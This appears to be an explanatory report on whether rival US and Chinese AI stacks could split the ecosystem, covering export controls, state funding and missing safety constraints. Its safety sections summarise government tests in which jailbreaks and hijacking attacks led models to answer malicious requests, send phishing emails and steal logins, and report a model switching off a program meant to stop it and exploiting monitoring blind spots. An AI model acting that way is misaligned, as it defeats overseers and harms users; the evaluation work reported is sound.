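# How state-backed rival AI systems could split the AI ecosystem, and what would be lost

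## What would it mean for AI to split into incompatible blocs?

Artificial intelligence services depend on an "AI stack" with several layers: chips, the software that drives them, models, the interfaces and protocols that connect models to other programs, and the rules that govern all of these. The United States and China dominate the supply. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, estimates that the United States has 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%, so most other countries build on American technology, Chinese technology or both.

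Some analysts expect this common base to split. *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States and China are each developing a stack that reduces dependence on the other, which is making the two stacks increasingly incompatible, and that companies and governments elsewhere may have to choose sides. The paper comes from the Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies and governments that would face this choice. If enough countries chose sides, the world would have AI blocs, groups of countries that rely mainly on one stack and coordinate their policy on it.

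The scenario at issue here adds a worry about safety. It consists of four claims:

1. A major power or an alliance funds a rival AI stack, meant to replace the one that others use.
2. The rival stack lacks some safety constraints that other systems carry. A safety constraint is any limit meant to prevent harm, such as a model's refusal to help with a weapon, or a test that a developer must run before release.
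3. Countries and developers divide between the stacks.
4. The stacks stop working together, and users lose the benefits of one large shared network.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. India's government funds both domestic AI and safety frameworks through the IndiaAI Mission, so state funding does not imply missing safeguards. A stack without safeguards might win no users abroad, or countries might take parts from both sides, as Singapore does by working with both Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. Countries could also sort themselves into two camps while their chips and models remained compatible. The fourth claim also doesn't depend on the second, because two stacks with equally strong safeguards could still be incompatible.

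This matters for how much confidence the whole story deserves. Someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it, would have to give the full chain about 24%. (The 70% is only for illustration.)

### The layers of the stack

Suppose a French bank puts a chatbot on its website. When a customer types a question, the bank's software sends it to a model through an application programming interface, or API, which lets two programs exchange data regardless of how each works internally. If the chatbot can also use other software to carry out tasks with many steps, it is an AI agent. To deal with another company's agent, it needs an agent protocol, a shared format in which agents identify themselves, find one another, exchange tasks and call tools.

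The model might be DeepSeek V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) lists it as an open model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it. With a closed model, the bank could only send questions to the developer's service.

The layer below the model is the software that drives the chips. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, an open-source framework, which passes their instructions to CUDA, the software platform of the American chip company Nvidia. CUDA runs them on chips such as Nvidia's H100, which perform many calculations at the same time. The last layer is the rules, which for a bank in France include the European Union's AI Act. The act requires documentation and monitoring for systems it classes as high-risk.

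China has a counterpart to each of these parts. Huawei makes the Ascend chips and CANN, the software that does for Ascend what CUDA does for Nvidia. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek develop models, and China has its own registration regime for algorithms. In this debate, a "rival architecture" means a whole separate stack of this kind, not the internal design of a neural network, which engineers also call its "architecture".

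Analysts disagree about where the stack begins and ends. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission counts three layers: infrastructure, models and applications. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* includes everything from raw materials and energy to phones and other devices, arguing that the usual narrower list emphasizes American strengths and leaves out markets where China could do well. Whether a country "has the full stack" therefore depends a good deal on which layers the speaker counts.

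The imaginary bank runs a Chinese model on American chips under European rules. Such mixtures are common, and CSET calls them partial sovereignty. France backs its own model developer, Mistral, which is building data centres with Nvidia. India develops language models at home but rents much of its cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A split would therefore have to separate stacks that already combine parts from several countries, and it need not produce just two blocs. The Center for Security Studies' *One, Two, or Two Hundred Internets?* (2022) treats a break of the internet into two and a break into many national networks as separate possibilities. Today's national AI programmes look more like the beginnings of many partial stacks than of two complete ones.

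### Degrees of fit

Interoperability is the ability of parts from different suppliers to work together without special conversion. Official definitions vary in strictness. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) requires hardware and software to work with other hardware and software in all the ways their makers intended. The OECD's *Data portability, interoperability and digital platform competition* (2021) requires only that digital services can work together and communicate. Many real products would meet the OECD's definition but not the EU's, so it helps to treat interoperability as a matter of degree.

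Two parts are fully compatible when a user can swap one for the other and keep working. DeepSeek has engineered its models for both Nvidia and Huawei processors, according to *Stack battles* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels economics institute Bruegel. An operator can run one of these models on either company's chips, so the two sides are compatible at this point in the stack.

Other parts fit only through a converter, which is software or hardware that lets two incompatible systems work together to some extent. Huawei offers one called torch_npu, a plug-in that runs standard PyTorch code on Ascend chips. It lets developers keep the framework they know, and Bruegel regards losing that framework as the biggest single drawback of leaving Nvidia. But converters tend to be imperfect. Chinese developers still report serious usability problems with CANN, which the plug-in does not eliminate.

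Parts are incompatible when neither of these routes exists. A developer who wrote code directly for CUDA, with no framework in between, has to rewrite it for Ascend.

These answers differ between layers and can change within a year or two. For example, Huawei announced only in August 2025 that it would open CANN's code to outside contributors.

Three ideas from economics help explain how much harm incompatibility does. The first is the network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join. The effect is direct when users come for each other, as on a social network, and indirect when more users in one group attract another group, as buyers attract sellers to an online marketplace (both examples are from Giovannetti and Siciliani, 2020, *The Impact of Data Portability on Platform Competition*). CUDA has an indirect network effect. Nvidia has the most chips in use,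 so developers write and tune their code for CUDA, and the growing library of tuned code gives the next buyer a reason to choose Nvidia. Economists have formal models of when such feedback loops lead one product to dominate a market.

A switching cost is any burden a user takes on by moving from one system to another. For a developer leaving CUDA, it includes rewriting code, losing its tuned libraries and not knowing how fast the new system will run. Multi-homing means using two or more competing systems at once, as a company does when it pays for both an American and a Chinese model. The OECD points out that interoperability makes multi-homing easier and can let people keep the benefits of network effects when they try a new service. If most countries multi-homed, the world would not be split into blocs in any strong sense, even if the suppliers were fierce rivals.

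Models themselves may not have strong network effects. Two doctoral students at the University of Manchester, writing for the Internet Governance Project in 2025, argued that language models do not need the universal compatibility that operating systems and networks need, and that there may be "no AI equivalent of Wintel". Wintel was the pairing of Windows software and Intel chips that set the standard for personal computers. Their argument seems right for a chatbot, which answers one person's question equally well whatever other people use, but less convincing for agents that have to find and instruct each other.

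### Technical, legal and diplomatic splits

People use "split" and "decoupling" for at least three different situations, and evidence for one often gets passed off as evidence for another.

A technical split means that the parts do not fit. CUDA code that will not run on an Ascend chip is a small example.

In a legal split, the technologies would work together, but rules prevent people from combining them. In October 2022 the United States banned exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China, although they would have worked there as well as anywhere else. The University System of Georgia prohibited DeepSeek in 2025 over worries about data and cybersecurity, not because of any technical incompatibility. Differing rules can also divide users without an outright ban. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, the connection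 of systems, from regulatory interoperability, the deliberate overlap and consistency between rules. A company may therefore have a working product that it cannot sell in some of its markets because the rules there differ.

In a diplomatic split, countries join rival groups, such as the AI alliances that the United States and China are now assembling. Joining does not itself change the technology in a country's data centres, and a member may keep buying from the other side for years. It may also have joined for reasons that have little to do with AI.

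The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A good converter can repair a technical split but can't get around an export ban, and harmonising the rules will not make CUDA code run on Ascend. A legal split can also help fund a technical one. American export controls, together with Chinese subsidies and procurement preferences, gave Huawei a captive home market, and revenue from that market now sustains CANN while it matures.

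### The internet as a comparison

People have predicted for years that the internet will break into national pieces, and its record is the closest thing available to a test of such predictions.

The internet is made up of networks called autonomous systems, each of which decides which others to connect to and what traffic to let through. They still form one internet because they all use the same protocols, above all the Internet Protocol (IP), which carries packets of data from a source to a destination. Milton Mueller's *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think* says that IP won a standards war in the early 1990s, and argues that network effects have defeated every later attempt at a technical break.

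Governments have instead divided what travels over the protocols. *Internet Fragmentation* (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016) calls this fragmentation "on" the internet, as opposed to fragmentation "of" it. China's filtering system, the Great Firewall, is the best-known case. Domino Theory's *China Can't Break the Internet* compares content to a train and the protocols to the tracks, with China stopping trains without changing the tracks. More than 30% of Chinese internet users regularly get past the filters with a virtual private network, which they could not do if China used different protocols.

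China stops there for practical reasons. Banking, trade and research all need the common network, and manufacturers want to build one device that connects everywhere. The state can also control what comes in without changing the protocols, because foreign traffic enters through three state-controlled telecommunications companies. When Huawei proposed a "New IP" at a United Nations telecommunications body in 2019, many people feared a separate Chinese internet. Riccardo Nanni, who studies China's role in internet governance, told Domino Theory that the proposal turned out to be a niche framework for communication between machines.

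The divisions have grown much harsher since Mueller wrote, around 2017. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) records a sixteenth straight year of decline in internet freedom. Iran imposed the longest nationwide shutdown in that series of reports, then rebuilt its services so that only a privileged few could reach global platforms. Russia, which gave itself legal powers in 2019 to cut its networks off from the rest of the world, has arranged to keep state-approved sites up while it shuts down the rest. Mueller's prediction about the technical core has still held up, since even Iran's national network runs on the Internet Protocol.

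That is mildly reassuring about only one half of the fourth claim. An Iranian who cannot open a foreign site has lost the benefits of the global network, even though the protocols still match. In AI, too, bans and licences alone could take away most of what a shared network gives users, even if every chip and model could still technically work with every other.

There is also good reason to doubt that AI will keep a common core as the internet has. IP was already close to universal, and no company owned it, by the time governments began restricting the internet. The nearest equivalent in AI chips is CUDA, which belongs to a single American company whose best products the United States has barred from China. Abandoning IP would cut a country off from the world's banks and websites the same day, while abandoning CUDA would leave it with slower chips and a great deal of software to rewrite,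 which a determined government can pay for.

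## Why would a government pay for a rival AI system, and how?

Governments already spend heavily on parts of the AI stack, and how much of the stack a state needs to own depends on its reason for spending. If it only wants to control what its citizens read from chatbots, it needs its own models, which could run on foreign chips. If it fears losing all access to foreign technology, it also needs its own chips and the machines to make them, which cost far more.

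CSET sorts national motives into national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power. This section divides them slightly more finely, into five: fear of being cut off, military independence, industrial policy, control of information, and influence abroad. Fear of being cut off has the most evidence, so the section covers it in the most detail.

### Military, economic and political motives

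An army that plans with AI doesn't want a foreign government to be able to switch that AI off. The United States treats AI chips as military goods. When it restricted their sale in October 2022, it said it wanted to limit China's ability to build advanced weapons and to speed up military planning, according to Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China’s Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). That gives China's armed forces a reason to want chips that the United States can't withhold. But a military could probably get by with a fairly small domestic supply, so this motive explains a protected national stack better than one built for export.

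Industrial policy is another reason for the spending. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes China's theory that models made for particular commercial needs will pay off sooner than the most advanced ones, and that low prices will open markets in developing countries. The American government has a large economic stake too. CSIS calculates that, excluding data centres and related investment, the US economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025.

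Control of information matters most in China, whose 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". An American developer is unlikely to build its main product around that rule, so China would want domestic models even without restrictions on its access to chips. The United States has a much weaker rule, a July 2025 executive order that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It does not apply to private users.

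Both countries also want influence. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". CSET reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai) markets "sovereign" AI to foreign governments. The buyer hosts a Chinese model on its own premises but still depends on Chinese technology. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, says China's Digital Silk Road, a programme of digital cooperation abroad, helps such models spread.

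### American chip controls since 2022

The fear of losing access is the easiest motive to test, because US export restrictions have given other governments so much evidence that access can be cut off. Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) starts in August 2022, when Washington limited sales of software for designing one advanced type of chip. That October, Washington required licences for sending China advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts, and restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make certain semiconductors. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the logic as a cascade that blocks the chips, then the tools that make them, then the components China would need to build those tools itself.

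US export policy has been erratic since then. Nvidia designed slower chips that met the limits, and an update in October 2023 restricted most of them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licensing. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

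In December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny export licences for such chips and began reviewing applications case by case.

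Chip deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, with both Washington and Beijing scrutinising them, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). In August China admitted a limited number of chips for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia nevertheless sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026).

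Kress spoke on 17 November, the day after the Commerce Department had issued its latest rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main changes:

- Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold works out at roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
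- The licence requirement for advanced chips now extends to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because Washington fears that buyers there will pass the chips on.
- Most of the AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone.

This record shows that access depends on decisions in Washington that can change several times in a year, not that the United States will always refuse to sell. A ministry planning data centres that should run for a decade may find this unpredictability harder to deal with than a steady ban.

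### Access to the models themselves

Until June 2026, an American ally could see this as mostly China's problem. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

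The government was worried about security because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order alarmed lawyers. The department had apparently never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. The order also relied on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners of every nationality.

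A second letter on 26 June let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

The bar lasted nineteen days and covered two models from one company, so a foreign business with a second supplier would have lost little. But no foreign customer could have prevented it, and the original order treated citizens of allied countries no better than anyone else. Rhodium Group reports a backlash from industry and middle powers, and says open-weight models have become more appealing because nobody can revoke a model that a user has already downloaded. A company in France or India can keep a spare model on servers it controls, as long as it can get chips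 to run it, and this costs much less than building a rival stack.

China soon seemed to be preparing a similar power. In early July Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The talks reportedly covered both open and closed models, including unreleased ones (Nusca, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, 2026). Trivium China interprets this as Beijing wanting the kind of control that Washington already exercised over Mythos (*Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models*, 2026).

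The formal proposal of 16 October was narrower. It covers 23 AI technologies but exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also excludes anything already public through open-source releases. But it does cover transfers of restricted technology, so a Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers.

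In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an explainer from the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) say open-source releases would get almost automatic approval. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed in 2025, would get extra help. Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the two developers received clearance later in October to keep selling abroad.

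The American order stopped remote use of a model, while the Chinese draft would allow remote use but require a licence to move a model abroad. That requirement would affect the "sovereign" installations that Zhipu sells. A government that buys one to avoid depending on Washington could need Beijing's permission for its next upgrade. So far, though, China has only proposed a licensing system, while the United States has cut people off.

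### How China pays

China's main policy for creating demand is "AI Plus", which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out in August 2025. It promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, energy and government, and the target is 70% penetration of AI agents, applications and devices by 2027. Rhodium Group calls the targets vague and difficult to quantify, so China's reports on whether it has met them will be weak evidence of how widely AI is used.

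Other programmes supply the money. The largest source is the national semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund. Its third round, in May 2024, had registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. A separate national fund for AI companies followed in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. These figures exclude spending by local authorities, which provide about 80% of the government support in Chinese industrial policy, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*.

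Beijing also guarantees domestic chips a market. In November 2025, according to press reports, the authorities told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and told projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones. The Financial Times reported the same month that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips, which need more power for the same work.

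State support has also favoured cheap open-weight models. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI (HAI) judges that government backing contributed substantially to their success, but that it was not the only cause and may not last.

Abroad, China uses development finance, training and cooperation agreements. AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary that tracks Chinese development finance, has counted AI projects in 77 countries. The count shows how widely the projects are spread but not how much any country depends on them, since one small project is enough to add a country to the total.

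The approach has drawbacks. Local governments back many competing firms at once, which pushes down prices and profits. Total profits in electric vehicles fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024. Support is also unpredictable, which makes investors wary and capital more expensive. CSIS reports that 34% of industries receive it for one year and about a quarter for more than a decade. Cheap, abundant products help win customers abroad, but thin profits make it harder for companies to pay for the next generation of chips themselves.

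### How the United States pays

The American programme relies on private capital. Investors value companies such as OpenAI highly despite their limited revenue, so the government has little need to fund models directly. Its largest direct subsidy goes to chips. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided more than $50 billion over six years for semiconductor research and manufacturing, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. In August 2025 the government also agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. CSIS sees that deal as a sign that the government prefers picking winning firms to picking winning sectors, which could limit competition.

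In its AI Action Plan, the US government promises more data centres, chip factories, energy infrastructure and skilled workers at home. A related executive order offers federal land and faster permits for large data centres, which lowers the cost of computing roughly as China's electricity discounts do. The government also aims to sell a complete American package abroad, from chips and cloud services to models and applications.

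Another July 2025 order set up the American AI Exports Program to do this. Groups of companies propose packages for particular foreign markets, and the Commerce Department chooses which get priority for government help. That help includes loans and guarantees from the Export-Import Bank and investment from the International Development Finance Corporation. The order did not set a total amount, so nobody can compare the program's size with that of Chinese lending.

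The export programme and the export controls work against each other. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand are plausible customers for an American package, but since November 2026 their own companies have needed licences for its most important part. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt. Zhipu already markets its installations in Malaysia and Singapore. Even before the new rule, experts cited in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) complained that Washington was improvising its decisions about access and damaging its own sales effort.

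### Europe's more limited effort

The European Union wants to depend less on both powers, but it is not trying to replace the whole American stack. Its most expensive project is a set of AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for developing advanced models. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven centres for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

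French president Emmanuel Macron wants the Union to apply sovereignty criteria when it selects the sites, and to prefer European suppliers in public procurement. He complained in November 2025 that China buys from Chinese suppliers and America prefers American ones, while Europe in practice favours foreign ones. Even so, much European AI infrastructure will run on Nvidia's chips. Europe is mainly paying for control over where the computing happens and who runs it. That control would not by itself make its systems incompatible with anyone else's.

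### Do export controls build up the rival?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that the United States should not abandon the Chinese market, and in April called doing so "a disservice to our country". His argument rests on the captive home market that export controls helped give Huawei, whose customers pay for its next chip and find the faults in its software. It doesn't depend on the billions of dollars Nvidia had at stake.

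Chip controls may have improved China's AI strategy as well as its chips. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, links the controls and sustained state support to China's focus on open models and rapid deployment. Rhodium Group agrees that the controls encouraged this approach, and thinks the resulting cheap models have broad appeal in countries where computing power is scarce.

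Defenders of the controls can accept much of this and still argue that the controls slow China down in ways that matter. Rhodium Group itself finds that the restrictions hold China's total AI computing power well below America's, and that Chinese developers repeatedly call the shortage a core constraint. Smuggling, renting foreign computers and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) only partly make up the difference. AsiaOne also reports that the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese companies are narrowing the gap. A ban on chips alone would give Huawei a market, but the ban on chipmaking equipment also limits how many chips anyone in China can make for that market.

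Some of China's effort would have happened anyway. The Big Fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014 and about 204 billion in its second in 2019, so the push for self-reliance began eight years before the October 2022 rule. The third round was 69% larger than the second, while the second was 47% larger than the first. This faster growth is consistent with the controls having sped up the effort, but it's weak evidence. There are only three rounds, and the second came months after the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist, which may already have affected its size.

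The H200 episode is the closest thing to a test of whether American controls drove China towards its own chips. If they did, loosening them should have weakened the drive, but Beijing rationed the imports. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was already saying in January that China was "rejecting" the chip. Chinese companies still wanted it and bought many once both governments allowed it, so the resistance came mainly from the state. The episode is consistent with Beijing always having meant to replace Nvidia, but also with three years of controls having convinced it that American supply was too unreliable, in which case the loosening came too late.

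Chinese chipmakers' order books could provide better evidence. If the chipmakers sell everything they can make and still have customers waiting, the extra customers that the controls send them add little for now, and the limits on equipment are working. If their factories have spare capacity, they need more customers, which a ban on Nvidia provides.

Comparing products would also help. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists parts of the supply chain that remain open to China, including older generations of chip technology. If Chinese firms replace foreign suppliers just as fast in those areas as in the blocked ones, industrial policy is probably the cause. Faster replacement in the blocked areas would favour Huang's side.

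The net effect should appear in the gap between the two countries' total AI computing power. A widening gap would support the defenders, while a narrowing gap would count against them only if Chinese-made chips were the cause. If smuggled or rented chips were narrowing it, that would suggest poor enforcement.

On the evidence so far, the controls have probably increased China's effort but reduced its results. People disagree mainly about how long that will last. Controls could hold China back for most of this decade and still leave it with a complete stack of its own in the next. That delay matters a great deal to someone who expects the decisive advances in AI within two or three years, but anyone who expects the contest to last decades should worry more about the competitor China could become.

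## Which safety constraints might a rival system lack?

A model's refusal to help with a weapon and a contract clause about surveillance are both safety constraints, but different people can remove them. A rival system could drop one and keep the other, so saying that it "lacks safeguards" means little without specifying which ones. At the end of 2026, leading Chinese models appear to have weaker safeguards against misuse than leading American ones, but Chinese law requires more of a chatbot before launch than American law does. The US government has also tried to remove one kind of constraint from the models its military buys.

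### Four kinds of constraint

| Constraint | Example | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | A model refuses to help write malware | The developer, or anyone who runs the model if its weights are open |
| Supplier usage policies | A contract forbids mass surveillance | The supplier, perhaps under pressure from a large customer |
| Tests and release rules | A developer must test a model before launch | The government that made the rule, or the company if the rule is its own |
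| Checks in hardware | A chip reports which country it is in | The chipmaker, or the government that required the check |

Developers train a model to refuse some requests, and many also run separate software that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. The developer of a closed model controls both safeguards, but someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the trained refusals and can remove those too. Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models therefore exposes the limits of safeguards that only a developer controls.

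Customers promise to follow a usage policy, but the supplier may have no technical means of enforcing it. Some suppliers don't ask for that promise. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that doesn't limit what people use the software for.

Tests and release rules constrain the developer. Companies can drop the ones they set themselves, and some official rules are nearly as easy to remove. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden order that required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government.

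Hardware checks are probably the hardest for a user to remove, but a country that designs its own chips can leave them out. A government that owned a whole stack could loosen all four kinds of constraint, but it would rarely need to. If it only wants a model that refuses nothing, it can download an existing model and strip out the refusals, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a rival stack.

### What government testers found in Chinese models

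Most of the public evidence on model safeguards comes from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its first large comparison, in September 2025, looked bad for China. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks on three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when tested with a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's refusals. The American models answered 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails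 and stole login details.

CAISI tested those models' successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. V4 was cheaper to use than the comparison model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. The eight-month figure measures only capability, though people sometimes cite it as if it were about safety. A model at any level of capability could refuse dangerous requests or comply with them.

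The fullest safeguard results are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI thinks it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The safeguard and security tests compared it with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The results were mixed:

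- CAISI made 30 requests for help with hacking that had a plainly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.
- In ten longer tasks, the model had to build a working attack on a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser. Nothing in the task was overtly malicious, and GLM-5.2 never refused.
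- GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones and in more detail.
- None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on its agents succeeded. Against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to the model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.

GLM-5.2's safeguards are therefore weak in some areas but not all. It resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's model did ten months earlier, although the tests and developers differ, so the two results don't establish a trend. The hacking results suggest that its refusals depend on whether the user sounds malicious, which is a gap because a competent attacker has no reason to reveal their purpose. But security teams also build attacks to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model that always refused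 would be less useful to them.

CAISI then worked with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), to assess Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is mainly about what the model can do. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack.

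The joint report's only finding on safeguards is that Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the report does not show how often the public versions would have refused.

### How much weight the tests can bear

CAISI is a US government body that evaluates rival Chinese models on orders from the White House, set out in the AI Action Plan. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency under such pressure might choose tests that Chinese models fail. CAISI's favourable findings on GLM-5.2 are some evidence that it reports what it finds, and British involvement in the Kimi test adds a little reassurance, though Britain is a close American ally.

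A larger problem is that the safeguard tests compared different kinds of product. CAISI used the American models through their developers' services, with system-level safeguards on, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them without such safeguards. Users who host GLM-5.2 themselves would get the same setup, but customers of Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test, might meet extra filters. CAISI also left American open-weight models out of the GLM-5.2 safeguard comparison, so some of the gap may come from differences between open and closed models rather than between countries.

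Chinese testers have also found problems, which makes it hard to dismiss the American results as propaganda. In 2025, CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, tested the safety of 15 Chinese coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT kept most of its results anonymous, so buyers can't use them to avoid the worst models.

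More recently, a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions. But AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model could switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit blind spots in monitoring, and, in long tasks, obey instructions meant to deceive it.

Chinese companies publish few safety test results of their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 (3.6%), and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately. The review covers only Chinese firms, so it doesn't measure the gap with American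 firms.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented government attempt to remove a safety constraint took place in the United States and concerned a usage policy. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed history.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Their contracts were looser than the company's commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with those limits in place, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

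That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy in a memorandum directing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Hegseth also argued in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*.

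Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because AI makes things possible that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law.

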